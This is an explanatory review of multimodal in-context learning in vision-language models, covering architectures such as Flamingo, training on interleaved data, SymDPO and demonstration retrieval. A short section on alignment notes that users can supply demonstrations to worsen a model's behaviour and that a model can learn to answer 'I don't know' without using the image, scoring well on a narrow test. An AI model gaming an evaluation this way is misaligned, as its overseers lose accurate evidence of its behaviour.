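# Multimodal in-context learning in vision-language models and its effects on alignment

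## What it means to learn from examples of images and text

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. Many VLMs can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers call this in-context learning (ICL), or multimodal ICL when the examples contain images as well as text. Each example, called a demonstration, consists of an image, a question about it and the answer. The query follows the last demonstration and consists of a new image and a question, which the model must answer.

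Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, give their models an odd-one-out puzzle like this one. The first image shows blue circles with one grey circle and one blue star among them. The question is which item is the odd one out, and the answer given is "grey". The second image shows green squares with one red square and one green triangle among them, and the answer to the same question is "red". The query is an image of yellow triangles with one purple triangle and one yellow circle among them, and no answer is given.

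The right answer is "purple", but someone who saw only the last image could just as well defend "circle". In both demonstrations, the answer names the odd colour rather than the odd shape, so the model has to infer that it should do the same here. If the two answers had been "star" and "triangle", the right answer for the same three images would be "circle". In one failure that Wang and Li describe, a model answered "star" when the odd colour was grey, even though all four demonstrations had named the odd colour.

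Wang and Li write the general case as a formula:

`Y_q = M((I_1, Q_1, Y_1), ..., (I_n, Q_n, Y_n), (I_q, Q_q))`

M is the model, and each triple (I, Q, Y) is one demonstration, made up of an image, a question and the correct answer. The number of demonstrations, or "shots", is n, so the puzzle above is a 2-shot prompt. The pair (I_q, Q_q) is the query, and Y_q is the answer that the model predicts. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023), which covers the text-only case, explains that the model in effect gives every candidate answer a probability based on the whole prompt and chooses the most probable one. In the puzzle, the demonstrations work if they make "purple" more probable than "circle".

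### Examples in the prompt and examples in training

The older way to teach a model a task is fine-tuning, in which a developer collects labelled examples, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights until its answers fit them. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) contrasted fine-tuning with a method they named in-context learning. They gave their model, GPT-3, between 10 and 100 demonstrations in its prompt, about as many as would fit, without changing its weights. They called a prompt with several demonstrations "few-shot", a prompt with one "one-shot" and a prompt with only an instruction "zero-shot". The term "few-shot" can be confusing because, as Dong and colleagues point out, "few-shot learning" elsewhere in machine learning usually means adjusting the weights on a small number of examples.

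In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps nothing from the demonstrations once the prompt is gone. One copy of a model can therefore name odd colours for one user and odd shapes for the next. But every query must include the demonstrations, and the model must process them each time.

### Recognising a task and learning one

"Learning" may be too strong a word for some of what models do with examples in a prompt. Brown and colleagues said in a footnote that their terms left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or only recognised patterns from its training. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) defines these two possibilities and gives a way to measure each.

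Task recognition means that the demonstrations tell the model which of the tasks it already knows is wanted. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews, each followed by "The sentiment is positive" or "The sentiment is negative". A language model has met plenty of such text in training and can judge the next review from what it knows. It does not need to check which review carries which label. In Pan and colleagues' formal version, the prediction depends on the set of inputs and the set of labels but not on how they pair up:

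`p(y | x_test, {(x_i, y_i)}) = p(y | x_test, {x_i}, {y_i})`

So a prompt that calls a great film "negative" may do little harm.

Task learning means that the model learns a new rule from the demonstrations. For example, if we replace the labels on film reviews with 0 and 1, and choose at random for each prompt which digit means praise, the model can learn the rule only from how the demonstrations pair reviews with digits. A model that ignores those pairings can do no better than chance.

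Pan and colleagues tested these variants on 16 text classification datasets with three families of language models: GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT. With random labels, which allow only task recognition, even the smallest GPT-3 model (350 million parameters) beat chance by about 10 points after eight demonstrations. Larger models and longer prompts improved on this by almost nothing. With abstract labels, small models gained little from more demonstrations, but the largest improved steadily. With 16 demonstrations, the biggest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with normal ones. Scale helped much less on natural language inference, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another.

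These are text-only results on models from 2020 to 2023. Pan and colleagues also caution that a large model might translate the digits back into "positive" and "negative", which would make its task learning an advanced form of recognition. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) followed language models through their training and found that task recognition and task learning compete, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

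The distinction matters more with images because a model can take cues from both the pictures and the text. In the odd-colours puzzle, a VLM can already name colours, and the words "grey" and "red" show that the answer should be a colour. A model could get that far without using the first two images. If the two answers were swapped, so that the blue circles were labelled "red" and the green squares "grey", a model that works by recognition should still answer "purple". The puzzle has no single answer without its demonstrations, but solving it does not prove that the model learned anything from their pictures.

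Most benchmarks are even weaker evidence of learning from examples. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) divides the field's tasks by whether they make sense without demonstrations. Describing an image or answering a common-sense question about it makes sense without them, because the query alone determines the answer. Working out an unknown arithmetic operator from solved cases, or naming an object by an invented category, requires demonstrations. When a task makes sense without demonstrations, it is hard to tell what a higher score with them means. Visual question answering, the most common test, often counts only exact matches with a reference answer, so "red" is marked correct but "The bus is red" may not be. A model that picks up from four demonstrations that answers should be one word long will score higher without having learned anything about the content of the images. A good score shows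 learning only on tasks where recognising the task and its format would not be enough to do well.

### From GPT-3 to models that take many images

GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and accepted only text as input. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues also found that larger models tended to benefit more from demonstrations. This made it attractive to add image input to a large language model and see whether the ability to learn from demonstrations carried over.

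A year later, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues at DeepMind tried this in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021). They left a 7-billion-parameter language model unchanged and trained only an image encoder to feed it. The visual training of this system, called Frozen, used only single images with captions, yet its accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, rose from 29.5% with no demonstrations to 38.2% with four. They also trained a "blind" version on blacked-out images, and its accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.3%. Frozen gained 8.7 points and the blind version gained 7.1, so most of the improvement did not depend on seeing the images.

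The same work contains an early test of task learning from pictures. The prompt showed images of two kinds of object under nonsense names, "dax" and "blicket", and then asked for the name of a new one, which can't be worked out from the text alone. With five images of each kind, Frozen was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing between the two names and 45.3% for a blind version. With five names to choose from, it stayed close to the 20% expected by chance. Even the positive result is narrow, since Frozen may well have known cats and dogs from its captions and only had to attach new names to them. In a harder variant, the questions used the new names to ask about another picture. Frozen's accuracy rose from 1.6% without example images to 7.9% with five of each kind, a small effect that does come from the pictures, since the blind version never got above 1.3%.

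DeepMind's next model made the method look practical. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) connected a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model through new layers and trained the result partly on web pages that alternate images and text. The largest version had 80 billion parameters. With 32 demonstrations per task, it beat the best fine-tuned systems on 6 of 16 benchmarks, although those systems had used around a thousand times more task-specific data. On VQAv2, its score rose from 56.3% "zero-shot" to 67.6% with 32 demonstrations, still well below the fine-tuned record of 80.2%. The "zero-shot" prompt included two demonstrations with the images removed, so the model had already seen what an answer should look like. This makes the further rise of 11 points somewhat harder to attribute to format alone.

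DeepMind did not release Flamingo's weights or training data, so outside researchers could not study it. Two groups built open counterparts in 2023. Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023), in *OpenFlamingo*, released five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that reached between 80% and 89% of the corresponding Flamingo models' performance on average. But on the question-answering benchmark VQAv2, the 9-billion version of OpenFlamingo gained much less from examples than Flamingo's did. Flamingo's score rose from 51.8% with no demonstrations to 60.4% with 32, while OpenFlamingo's rose from 52.7% to 53.3%. Hugging Face led the other effort. *OBELICS* (2023) describes an open collection of 141 million web pages with 353 million images, and the IDEFICS models trained on it, which have 9 and 80 billion parameters.

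Much of what researchers know about multimodal ICL comes from these open models and others of 2023 and 2024. Newer open families such as Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3, which Wang and Li tested, also accept several images in one prompt. Developers have also added instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses, but it may not improve ICL. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) compared seven VLMs on image captioning and found that instruction tuning made models better at following instructions but could also make them rely less on the demonstrations. The VLMs discussed here output only text, but a separate line of work, which *UniICL* (2026) combines with this one, uses examples to steer the editing or generation of images.

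### Two senses of "alignment"

The word "alignment" has two meanings in the literature on VLMs. In AI safety, it means that a model acts as people intend, which is often described as being helpful, honest and harmless. For a VLM, that includes describing what the image shows, admitting when the image does not contain the answer, and refusing harmful requests. In computer vision, the word usually refers to the match between a model's internal representations of images and of text, so a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" should have similar representations. This report calls the second meaning "cross-modal alignment" and uses "alignment" alone only for the first.

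Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024) use "alignment" in two senses in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*. Under "Improving alignment" they discuss instruction tuning, training on human preferences, and multimodal in-context learning, including the model Otter, which learned from 2.8 million instructions that came with in-context examples. Elsewhere they describe filters that rank web images by their "multimodal alignment" with a caption, which is a similarity score between two vectors. Wang and Li also mean this cross-modal kind when they find a lack of alignment between visual and textual representations. Poor matching of images and words can make a model untruthful, for example if it mentions a dog that is not in the picture. But a model can also match images and words perfectly and still help with a harmful request.

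One question about multimodal in-context learning is whether the model learns from the pictures in the demonstrations or only from the words around them. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) calls this contested and cites studies that attribute the gains to text and prompt format, or to shortcuts such as copying an answer from the prompt or choosing the most common answer there.

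The other question is whether examples make a model better behaved. Alayrac and colleagues suggested in 2022 that Flamingo's few-shot ability could help against biased and toxic outputs. This is attractive because users can supply examples without access to the weights, but users who want worse behaviour can do the same. How far such an improvement can be trusted depends on what the model learned from the examples. For instance, demonstrations may answer unanswerable questions with "I don't know". *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* argues that a model can learn this response format without relying on visual evidence. Such a model would also decline to answer when the image clearly shows the answer, but it would still get full marks on a test containing only unanswerable questions.

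## How images enter the prompt and how training builds the ability

A language model processes its prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. To use an image, a VLM must first turn it into vectors of the same kind.

### From pixels to visual tokens

The first component is a vision encoder, a network that turns an image's pixels into a grid of vectors, one for each region. Alayrac and colleagues trained Flamingo's encoder to match images with their captions, then froze it.

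A second component converts this grid into visual tokens, the vectors that the language model receives. The simplest kind, a projector, uses one or more layers to convert each vector separately, so an image with 500 regions becomes 500 visual tokens. Flamingo instead used a resampler, which has 64 learned vectors that each collect information from the whole grid through attention. In attention, a token draws information from other tokens, with a weight for each. The resampler produces 64 visual tokens regardless of the grid's size.

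### Two ways to connect images and words

Flamingo keeps the visual tokens outside the sequence of words. The new layers that join its two frozen parts sit between the layers of the language model, and in them the text tokens draw information from the visual tokens. This is called cross-attention because it runs from one sequence to another. Each new layer computes:

`y = x + tanh(a) · CrossAttention(x, image)`

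Here x is a text token's vector as it leaves the previous layer, and y is the vector passed to the next step. The layer's number a starts at 0 and is adjusted during training. Since tanh(0) = 0, y initially equals x, and the system behaves exactly like the original language model. Without this gate, new layers with random weights would feed noise into a language model whose own weights can't adapt to it. Training can still open the gate because the slope of tanh at 0 is 1. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes a further step in each block, a feed-forward layer with its own gate.

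Alayrac and colleagues tested these choices on a 3-billion-parameter Flamingo with four demonstrations. They divided its score on each of five benchmarks by the best published score and averaged the results. The full design reached 70.7%. Removing the gate lowered the average to 66.5% and made training unstable. When they trained the language model's weights as well, the average was 62.7%, which they attributed to the model forgetting what it had learned from text.

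In Flamingo's cross-attention layers, each text token can attend only to the image just before it. When the model answers the query, these layers therefore give it access to only the query image. Information about the demonstration images can reach the answer only through the text tokens that followed them, via the language model's self-attention. Alayrac and colleagues found that this worked better than letting each text token attend to all earlier images. It also let a model trained on at most five images at a time benefit from 32 demonstrations.

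The design that is now more common puts the visual tokens in the same sequence as the words. Doveh, Perek and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multimodal In-Context Learning for Vision & Language Models*, write it for one image as:

`D(T_1 ⊕ P(E(I)) ⊕ T_2)`

E is the vision encoder, P the projector and D the language model. T_1 and T_2 are the text before and after the image, and ⊕ joins sequences end to end. With several demonstrations, the pattern repeats. The language model needs no new layers, and the words of the query can attend directly to every demonstration image. In LLaVA, the open model family that Doveh and colleagues built on, developers first train the projector alone and then train it together with the language model.

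### How long the prompt becomes

Putting images in the sequence makes the prompt much longer. Suppose that an image takes 256 tokens, the question and answer of a demonstration take 20 together, and the question in the query takes 15. A prompt with k demonstrations then has this many tokens:

`k × (256 + 20) + 256 + 15`

If a 40-token description replaces each image, the 256s become 40s.

| Demonstrations | Tokens with images | Tokens with descriptions |
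|---|---|---|
| 0 | 271 | 55 |
| 4 | 1,375 | 295 |
| 16 | 4,687 | 1,015 |
| 32 | 9,103 | 1,975 |

With 16 demonstrations, the version of the prompt with images is 4.6 times as long as the version without them. The computation needed for attention grows faster than the length because each token attends to all the tokens before it, so the longer prompt has about 21 times as many pairs of tokens. Visual tokens make up 93% of the longer prompt. If each answer is two tokens long, the 16 answers together make up less than 1%.

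Flamingo avoids most of this because its language model would process only about 335 text tokens for the same 16 demonstrations. Each text token would attend to 64 visual tokens, regardless of the number of demonstrations.

In 2024 these lengths strictly limited how many images some models could take. Doveh and colleagues worked with about 500 tokens per image and a context of about 2,000 tokens, which left room for three images, two for demonstrations and one for the query. Newer systems have far more room. *UniICL*, from March 2026, describes training on prompts with eight demonstrations and sequences of up to 20,480 tokens, or 28,672 once the training included image generation. But a larger context doesn't increase the answers' share of the prompt, and *UniICL* suggests that this dilution is one reason why extra demonstrations sometimes lower a model's score.

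### Why web pages make good training data

A caption dataset pairs each image with one text, so a model trained only on such pairs never has to relate one image to another or use an earlier caption to write a later one. When Flamingo trains on web pages with several images, it predicts each piece of text from all the text and images before it. On a page about bird species, for example, the first two captions help it predict the form and subject of the third. A prompt with demonstrations has much the same structure as such a page.

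Alayrac and colleagues collected interleaved data, meaning documents in which images and text alternate, from about 43 million web pages. Each training example was a passage of 256 text tokens with up to five images. Leaving this dataset out lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's overall score from 70.7% to 53.4%, while leaving out the image-caption pairs lowered it only to 60.9%. The interleaved pages evidently helped captioning much more than question answering. Without them, the model's score with four demonstrations fell from 86.5 to 54.1 on COCO, a captioning benchmark, but only from 55.8% to 52.7% on VQAv2, a question-answering benchmark.

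Dos Santos and colleagues made the broadest comparison of interleaved and paired training, using seven models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and four different architectures. OpenFlamingo, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave and two versions of Idefics2 were trained on interleaved data, while LLaVA v1.5 and two versions of InstructBLIP were trained on image-text pairs. The models captioned images from three benchmarks, COCO, Flickr30K and NoCaps. For each query image, the researchers retrieved the most similar images and their captions from the COCO training set and placed the most similar one last in the prompt. They scored the output with CIDEr-D, which measures how much wording a caption shares with human-written captions.

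Models with interleaved training generally improved as the number of demonstrations rose, although LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave only stayed stable. Models with paired training got worse, and LLaVA v1.5 scored zero with eight or more demonstrations. One of the two InstructBLIP models levelled off at eight demonstrations, while the other kept declining. Dos Santos and colleagues suspect the first did better because the text training of its language model, Flan-T5, included few-shot prompts.

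This comparison is weaker evidence for interleaved data than it looks because the models differ in many other ways. By the researchers' count, Idefics2 had trained on 351 million examples and LLaVA v1.5 on 0.15 million. Prompt length may also explain part of LLaVA v1.5's collapse. At the 500 tokens per image that Doveh and colleagues give for the same model family, the images in eight demonstrations and a query take about 4,500 tokens, more than twice the context length they used. The Flamingo experiment provides stronger evidence because it compared versions of one model.

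### What the models attended to

Dos Santos and colleagues also replaced the demonstration images with black ones and kept the captions, and most models scored about the same. When the researchers removed the images, OpenFlamingo's scores hardly changed, and the LLaVA models and one InstructBLIP model improved. The base version of Idefics2 got much worse. Black images had not hurt it this way, so the cause was probably that captions without images looked unlike anything in its training. The researchers conclude that these models learn from the captions in the prompt and do not "see" the pictures. That conclusion may be too strong, because captioning needs little help from example pictures. The retrieved captions described images similar to the query, so they were useful on their own.

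The attention analysis covered the five models that have a decoder-only language model and take visual tokens in the same sequence as text. For each layer, the researchers averaged the attention weights over all attention heads and test samples, then added up the weight that went to each image and each piece of text in a prompt with five demonstrations. In the Idefics2 and LLaVA models, most of the weight went to the very start of the prompt and to its end, where the query is. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave gave almost no weight to the demonstration images and more to their captions. LLaVA v1.5 gave high weights to the images in the early layers and little to the captions.

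InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B, the only one of the five models whose language model stayed frozen throughout training, concentrated its attention on images in its middle and late layers. Yet on Flickr30K and NoCaps it wrote better captions when the demonstration images were black than when they were real, so a high attention weight on an image doesn't show that the image helps. The weights also hardly differed between real and black images, which is consistent with the models making little use of the images' content.

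### Instruction tuning can weaken the ability

The evidence that instruction tuning can make a model rely less on demonstrations comes from Idefics2, the only model dos Santos and colleagues tested both before and after tuning. The tuned version captioned images much better than the base version with no demonstrations, and it did equally well with a plain prompt and a more elaborate one. But it gained less from demonstrations and levelled off below the base version, with a drop of about 20 CIDEr-D points. The base version attended to the demonstration captions in its middle and late layers, while the tuned version seemed to stop attending to the middle of the prompt after the first layer.

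A plausible explanation is that if instruction data mostly consists of requests a model can answer without examples, training no longer rewards the model for using them. However, one pair of models can't establish a general rule, and newer models can do well without demonstrations and still gain a lot from them. In *UniICL*'s tests of image understanding, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 60.9 without demonstrations and 73.5 with the number of demonstrations that worked best, while the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B went only from 51.9 to 53.5.

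### Training with demonstrations in the data

If ordinary instruction data teaches a model to ignore examples, the obvious fix is to put examples into the data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this early on with *Otter*, a version of OpenFlamingo fine-tuned on their dataset MIMIC-IT, whose instructions come with in-context examples. According to Bordes and colleagues, these examples may have instructions similar to the query's but different images, the same images but different instructions, or neighbouring frames from a video.

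Otter did poorly in later evaluations. *MANTIS* (2024) describes a model with the same OpenFlamingo base but different instruction data, which covered several kinds of reasoning over multiple images. This model beat Otter on every benchmark in the comparison. Doveh and colleagues gave Otter one labelled image from each of two categories and asked which category a third image belonged to. Its accuracy averaged 34.8% over five datasets, while random guessing would give 50%. A score that far below chance suggests that Otter had trouble with the answer format as well as with the images.

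*MMICL* (2023) changed how a prompt presents several images and introduced a new training dataset, MIC. It claims to reduce "language bias", the tendency to answer from the text and neglect the image. Its headline results on the benchmarks MME and MMBench are zero-shot, so they are not evidence that the model learns from demonstrations.

Doveh and colleagues made a simpler change to LLaVA-1.5. They wrote the demonstrations as successive turns of one conversation, each with its own image, and trained the model on the answer in every turn. With S for the question, I for the image and R for the answer, the loss is:

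`L = −Σ_i log p(R_i | S_1, I_1, R_1, ..., S_i, I_i)`

In each conversation, the first turn trains zero-shot answering, the second trains answering with one demonstration, and so on. All turns in a conversation also share a concept, such as colour. Interleaved web pages don't guarantee a shared concept, and Doveh and colleagues think this is why models trained on them did poorly here.

On the five two-category datasets, which cover food, cars, dogs, birds and flowers, the new model averaged 85.8%. LLaVA-1.6, the best of the other models, averaged 73.0%, and IDEFICS, which had interleaved training, averaged 59.3%. But the labels were real category names, so a model that could already recognize the dishes or cars could have answered without the example images. On other tasks, going from no demonstrations to two raised the new model's accuracy from 87.4% to 95.4% on multiple-choice questions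 and from 0% to 23.4% on captions. Only exact matches counted as correct, so much of the captioning gain may come from copying the expected wording. General ability barely declined, with MME perception scores of 1,531 before and 1,520 after.

### Training with arbitrary symbols

None of this forces a model to look at the demonstration images, because it can infer so much from the words in ordinary answers. *SymDPO* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaced the answers with meaningless strings. Suppose one demonstration pairs an image of something narrow with the answer "rhondda", and another pairs an image of something wide with "odwyer". If the query image shows something narrow, the right answer is "rhondda", and a model can only find it by working out which string goes with which kind of image. Pan and colleagues had used abstract labels to test task learning on text, and *SymDPO*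 turns that test into training data for VLMs.

SymDPO also changes the loss. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected:

`L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))]`

x is the whole prompt with its images, y_w is the preferred answer ("rhondda"), and y_l is the rejected one ("odwyer", or an ordinary answer that is wrong). π is the probability under the model in training, and π_ref is the probability under the same model before this training. σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the probability of the preferred answer rises more, relative to its starting value, than the probability of the rejected one.

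Jia and colleagues trained OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS on 10,000 such examples, which took about an hour on eight GPUs. With 16 demonstrations, IDEFICS-9B's score rose from 99.7 to 107.9 on COCO captions and from 57.0% to 58.2% on VQAv2. DPO with ordinary answers barely changed either score. In their main results, gains on question answering ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 points across all models and shot counts.

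These gains are small, but the benchmarks are a poor measure of the training because they hardly require a model to use the demonstration images. Removing those images is a better test. The original OpenFlamingo did as well or better without them, whereas the SymDPO-trained version did clearly worse. Both the symbols and the preference loss seem to matter, since training on the same symbolic data with the usual next-token loss did not work well and even hurt captioning. A mix with 70% symbolic data worked best overall.

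*UniICL*, a more recent approach, relies mostly on the amount and variety of its training data. The training set has 766,868 prompts with eight demonstrations each, covering image understanding, generation and editing. For some tasks, software picks demonstrations that resemble the query but differ from one another. For others, it picks demonstrations that satisfy an explicit rule, such as showing a woman in red. Training on this data raised the base model BAGEL's best average understanding score from 59.3 to 77.0, and an added module raised it to 78.9. The module summarises how the response in each demonstration relates to the instruction, then uses the summaries to scale the output of the attention layers. Like Flamingo's gate, it has almost no effect at the start of training.

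Those scores come from a benchmark with nearly the same task types as the training data, which favours the trained model. On VL-ICL-Bench, a separate benchmark, the best average understanding score rose from 55.9 to 66.4. But the zero-shot average rose more, from 8.6 to 20.3, so the average gain from demonstrations did not grow. It did grow on one image-classification task, where both models score zero without demonstrations and the best score rose from 72.0 to 83.5. That improvement must come from how the model uses its examples.

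## Choosing, ordering and counting the examples

Someone who can't retrain a VLM can still decide what goes into its prompt. They first retrieve a handful of demonstrations from a store of labelled examples, then put them in order, and finally add wording around them, such as an instruction and separators that mark where a question ends and its answer begins.

### Picking the most similar images

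The usual starting point for retrieval is RICES, short for retrieval-based in-context example selection. It picks the stored examples whose images lie closest to the query image. A frozen vision encoder, often CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, first turns each image into a single vector. A program then computes the cosine similarity between the query's vector q and the vector v of each stored image:

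`cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (|q| |v|)`

The numerator multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. The program keeps the k examples with the highest values and puts them in the prompt, often with the most similar one just before the query.

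Suppose the query shows a dog on a beach and has the vector (3, 4). Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for this example.

| Stored image | v | q · v | Product of lengths | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | (4, 3) | 24 | 25 | 0.96 |
| Dog in snow | (12, 5) | 56 | 65 | 0.86 |
| Horse on a beach | (0, 2) | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Car on a road | (2, 0) | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |

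With k = 2, RICES picks the two dogs, so the prompt shows the dog in snow, then the dog on grass, then the query. These are good demonstrations for the question "What animal is this?" For "Where is this?", the horse on the beach would probably help more, but RICES picks the same two dogs because it compares only images.

When Alayrac and colleagues used RICES to choose 16 demonstrations out of 5,000, Flamingo's ImageNet classification improved by 9.2% over random choice. Flamingo was still less accurate than its own vision encoder alone. Awadalla, Gao and colleagues also found large gains from RICES for their OpenFlamingo-9B, including 19.2 points with 32 demonstrations on HatefulMemes, a test of recognising hateful memes. But on Flickr30K captions, RICES lowered the score with 4 demonstrations by 13.1 points. They suspect that the retrieved images were so similar to the query that the model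 repeated their captions, including wrong details.

### Order and wording

In the broadest study of all three steps, *What Factors Affect Multi-Modal In-Context Learning?*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried 20 strategies on six models, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro. They tested captioning, question answering, classification and step-by-step reasoning, with three demonstrations in the standard prompt. All six models are old by now, so the results are more useful as a list of things to check than as rules.

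Qin and colleagues compared retrieving demonstrations with encoders that take only text, only images, or both. Retrieving by both beat choosing at random by 3.84 points on average, though this average mixes several kinds of score. Most of Gemini Pro's gain came from captioning and question answering. On classification, it was right 68.2% of the time with no demonstrations, 63.7% with random ones and 65.2% with ones retrieved by image and text.

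The measure of similarity mattered much more. Replacing cosine similarity with straight-line distance lowered Gemini Pro's average from 68.2 to 54.0. In the example above, straight-line distance would rank the dog in snow last because its vector is so long. Choosing a more varied set of demonstrations also lowered the average, to 66.6.

Putting the image before the question and answer in each demonstration worked best. IDEFICS2 averaged 66.8 with this order and less than 57 when the image came last or between the question and the answer. A token can attend only to what comes before it, so an answer that precedes its image can't use it. This doesn't explain why putting only the question before the image also lowered the score.

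The order of the demonstrations made little difference. Putting the most similar one first, putting it last or shuffling them all changed the average by about one point in four of the five models and by about three points in OpenFlamingo. These results give little support to the practice of putting the most similar demonstration last.

An instruction at the start of the prompt raised every model's average score in this test, but by only 0.3 to 2.5 points. Instructions after the demonstrations or inside them generally lowered it. Removing separators lowered Gemini Pro's score by 3.4 points, far more than an instruction raised it. Qin and colleagues nevertheless consider separators less important here than in text-only prompts, because the switch from text to image already marks a boundary.

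### Choosing for the task

Li (2025), in *Advancing Multimodal In-Context Learning in Large Vision-Language Models with Task-Aware Demonstrations*, trained a small network, SabER, to choose and order demonstrations together. It works like a language model whose vocabulary is stored examples instead of words, picking one example at a time based on the query and the examples already chosen. A vector that combines the query image, the question and a short instruction steers its attention towards examples that suit the task. To build the training sequences, Li scored candidates with the same VLM that would later answer the queries, so each VLM needs its own SabER.

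SabER beat random choice on all nine datasets when scores were averaged over five VLMs, each given four demonstrations. On VQAv2, it scored 64.7%, compared with 62.3% for Lever-LM, an earlier network of the same kind, and 57.9% for random choice. Retrieval by image similarity did worse than random choice on five of the nine datasets. One of the five was HatefulMemes, where RICES had greatly helped OpenFlamingo with 32 demonstrations. A retrieval method that works for one model and prompt length may therefore fail for another.

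A newer method brings the task into the comparison without training anything. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TaskVICL*, run the VLM on each stored image and question and on the query. They record the model's internal vector at the last position of the input in every layer, just before it would answer. That position can attend to the whole image and the whole question, so the vector reflects both. The similarity of two examples a and b is the average over all L layers:

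`s(a, b) = (1/L) Σ_l cos(h_l(a), h_l(b))`

Here h_l is the vector in layer l. The researchers tested this on eight classification and question-answering datasets with four demonstrations per query, and the table gives the average scores.

| Demonstrations | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 38.8 |
| Random | 56.5 | 38.5 |
| RICES with a smaller CLIP encoder | 74.0 | 64.5 |
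| RICES with a larger CLIP encoder | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| TaskVICL | 81.4 | 68.1 |

Qwen3-VL did worse with random demonstrations than with none. Switching to the larger CLIP encoder improved its results almost as much as then switching to TaskVICL. RICES did best on classification. On the two question-answering datasets, Qwen3-VL scored slightly lower with RICES than without demonstrations, while TaskVICL raised both scores by 2 to 3.5 points.

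The NICO++ dataset has two questions for each photograph, one about the object and one about its surroundings. On the question about surroundings, Qwen3-VL reached 63.7% with TaskVICL and at most 46.4% with RICES. To find out why, Wang and colleagues kept the images that RICES had picked but paired each with the query's question and the correct answer for that image. Across both questions, this closed 7.2 points of the 10.1-point gap between TaskVICL and RICES with the smaller encoder. Most of TaskVICL's advantage therefore came from using demonstrations with the same question as the query, and a user could get much of it by filtering the stored examples by question type before running RICES.

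Retrieval may also do little more than supply answers for the model to copy. *TaskVICL* reports that a majority vote among the retrieved labels reached 81.1% on five classification datasets, compared with 83.5% for the VLM. *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (2024) had earlier found that the vote did better on some datasets. TaskVICL also needs access to a model's internal vectors, so it can't be used with models available only through an API.

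Images chosen for their similarity to the query can also be too similar to each other. If the task is to estimate a number, near-identical demonstrations may all have nearly the same answer and give no examples from the rest of the scale. In *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations*, Lee, Lin and Diao (2026) trained a selector to balance similarity against variety. It did better than nearest-neighbour retrieval on factual estimates, but nearest neighbours still worked best for subjective preferences.

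*ActICL* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains a VLM to search for its own demonstrations. The model describes what it needs, looks at previews, opens promising examples, adds or drops them, and decides when it has enough. Across seven benchmarks and three models, this method scored an average of 11.6 points higher than similarity retrieval. But the training also improves how the model answers, so better examples don't account for the whole gain. A cleaner test used the chosen examples to prompt GPT-5.6-Sol, which had no such training. With four demonstrations, its average over three benchmarks was 3.5 points higher than with standard retrieval.

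### From a few examples to thousands

Qin and colleagues saw no benefit from using more than three demonstrations, but models with longer contexts soon allowed far more. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to almost 2,000 examples from 14 datasets, which included photographs, medical scans, satellite images and drawings of molecules.

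Gemini 1.5 Pro improved on 13 of the 14 datasets. Its accuracy at naming land use in satellite images rose from 36.2% to 74.2% on EuroSAT, and its accuracy at classifying skin diseases rose from 33.3% to 56.5% on HAM10000. The exception was predicting from a drawing whether a drug molecule binds to its target, where accuracy stayed close to chance. These scores come from whichever number of examples worked best, so they are somewhat inflated. On eight datasets, Gemini was still improving at the largest number of examples tested.

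Jiang and colleagues summarise the rate of improvement with a straight line:

`score ≈ zero-shot score + b · log10(N + 1)`

N is the number of examples, and b is the gain from roughly ten times as many. For Gemini on EuroSAT, b was 20.6, so going from 9 examples to 99 should add about 21 points, and gaining another 21 points would take 999 examples. GPT-4o's results fit a line less well because its accuracy often dropped sharply with the first examples and recovered later. On pet breeds, its best score was 11 points above zero-shot, even though b was −3.7. The two open models in the study, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, gained nothing from examples.

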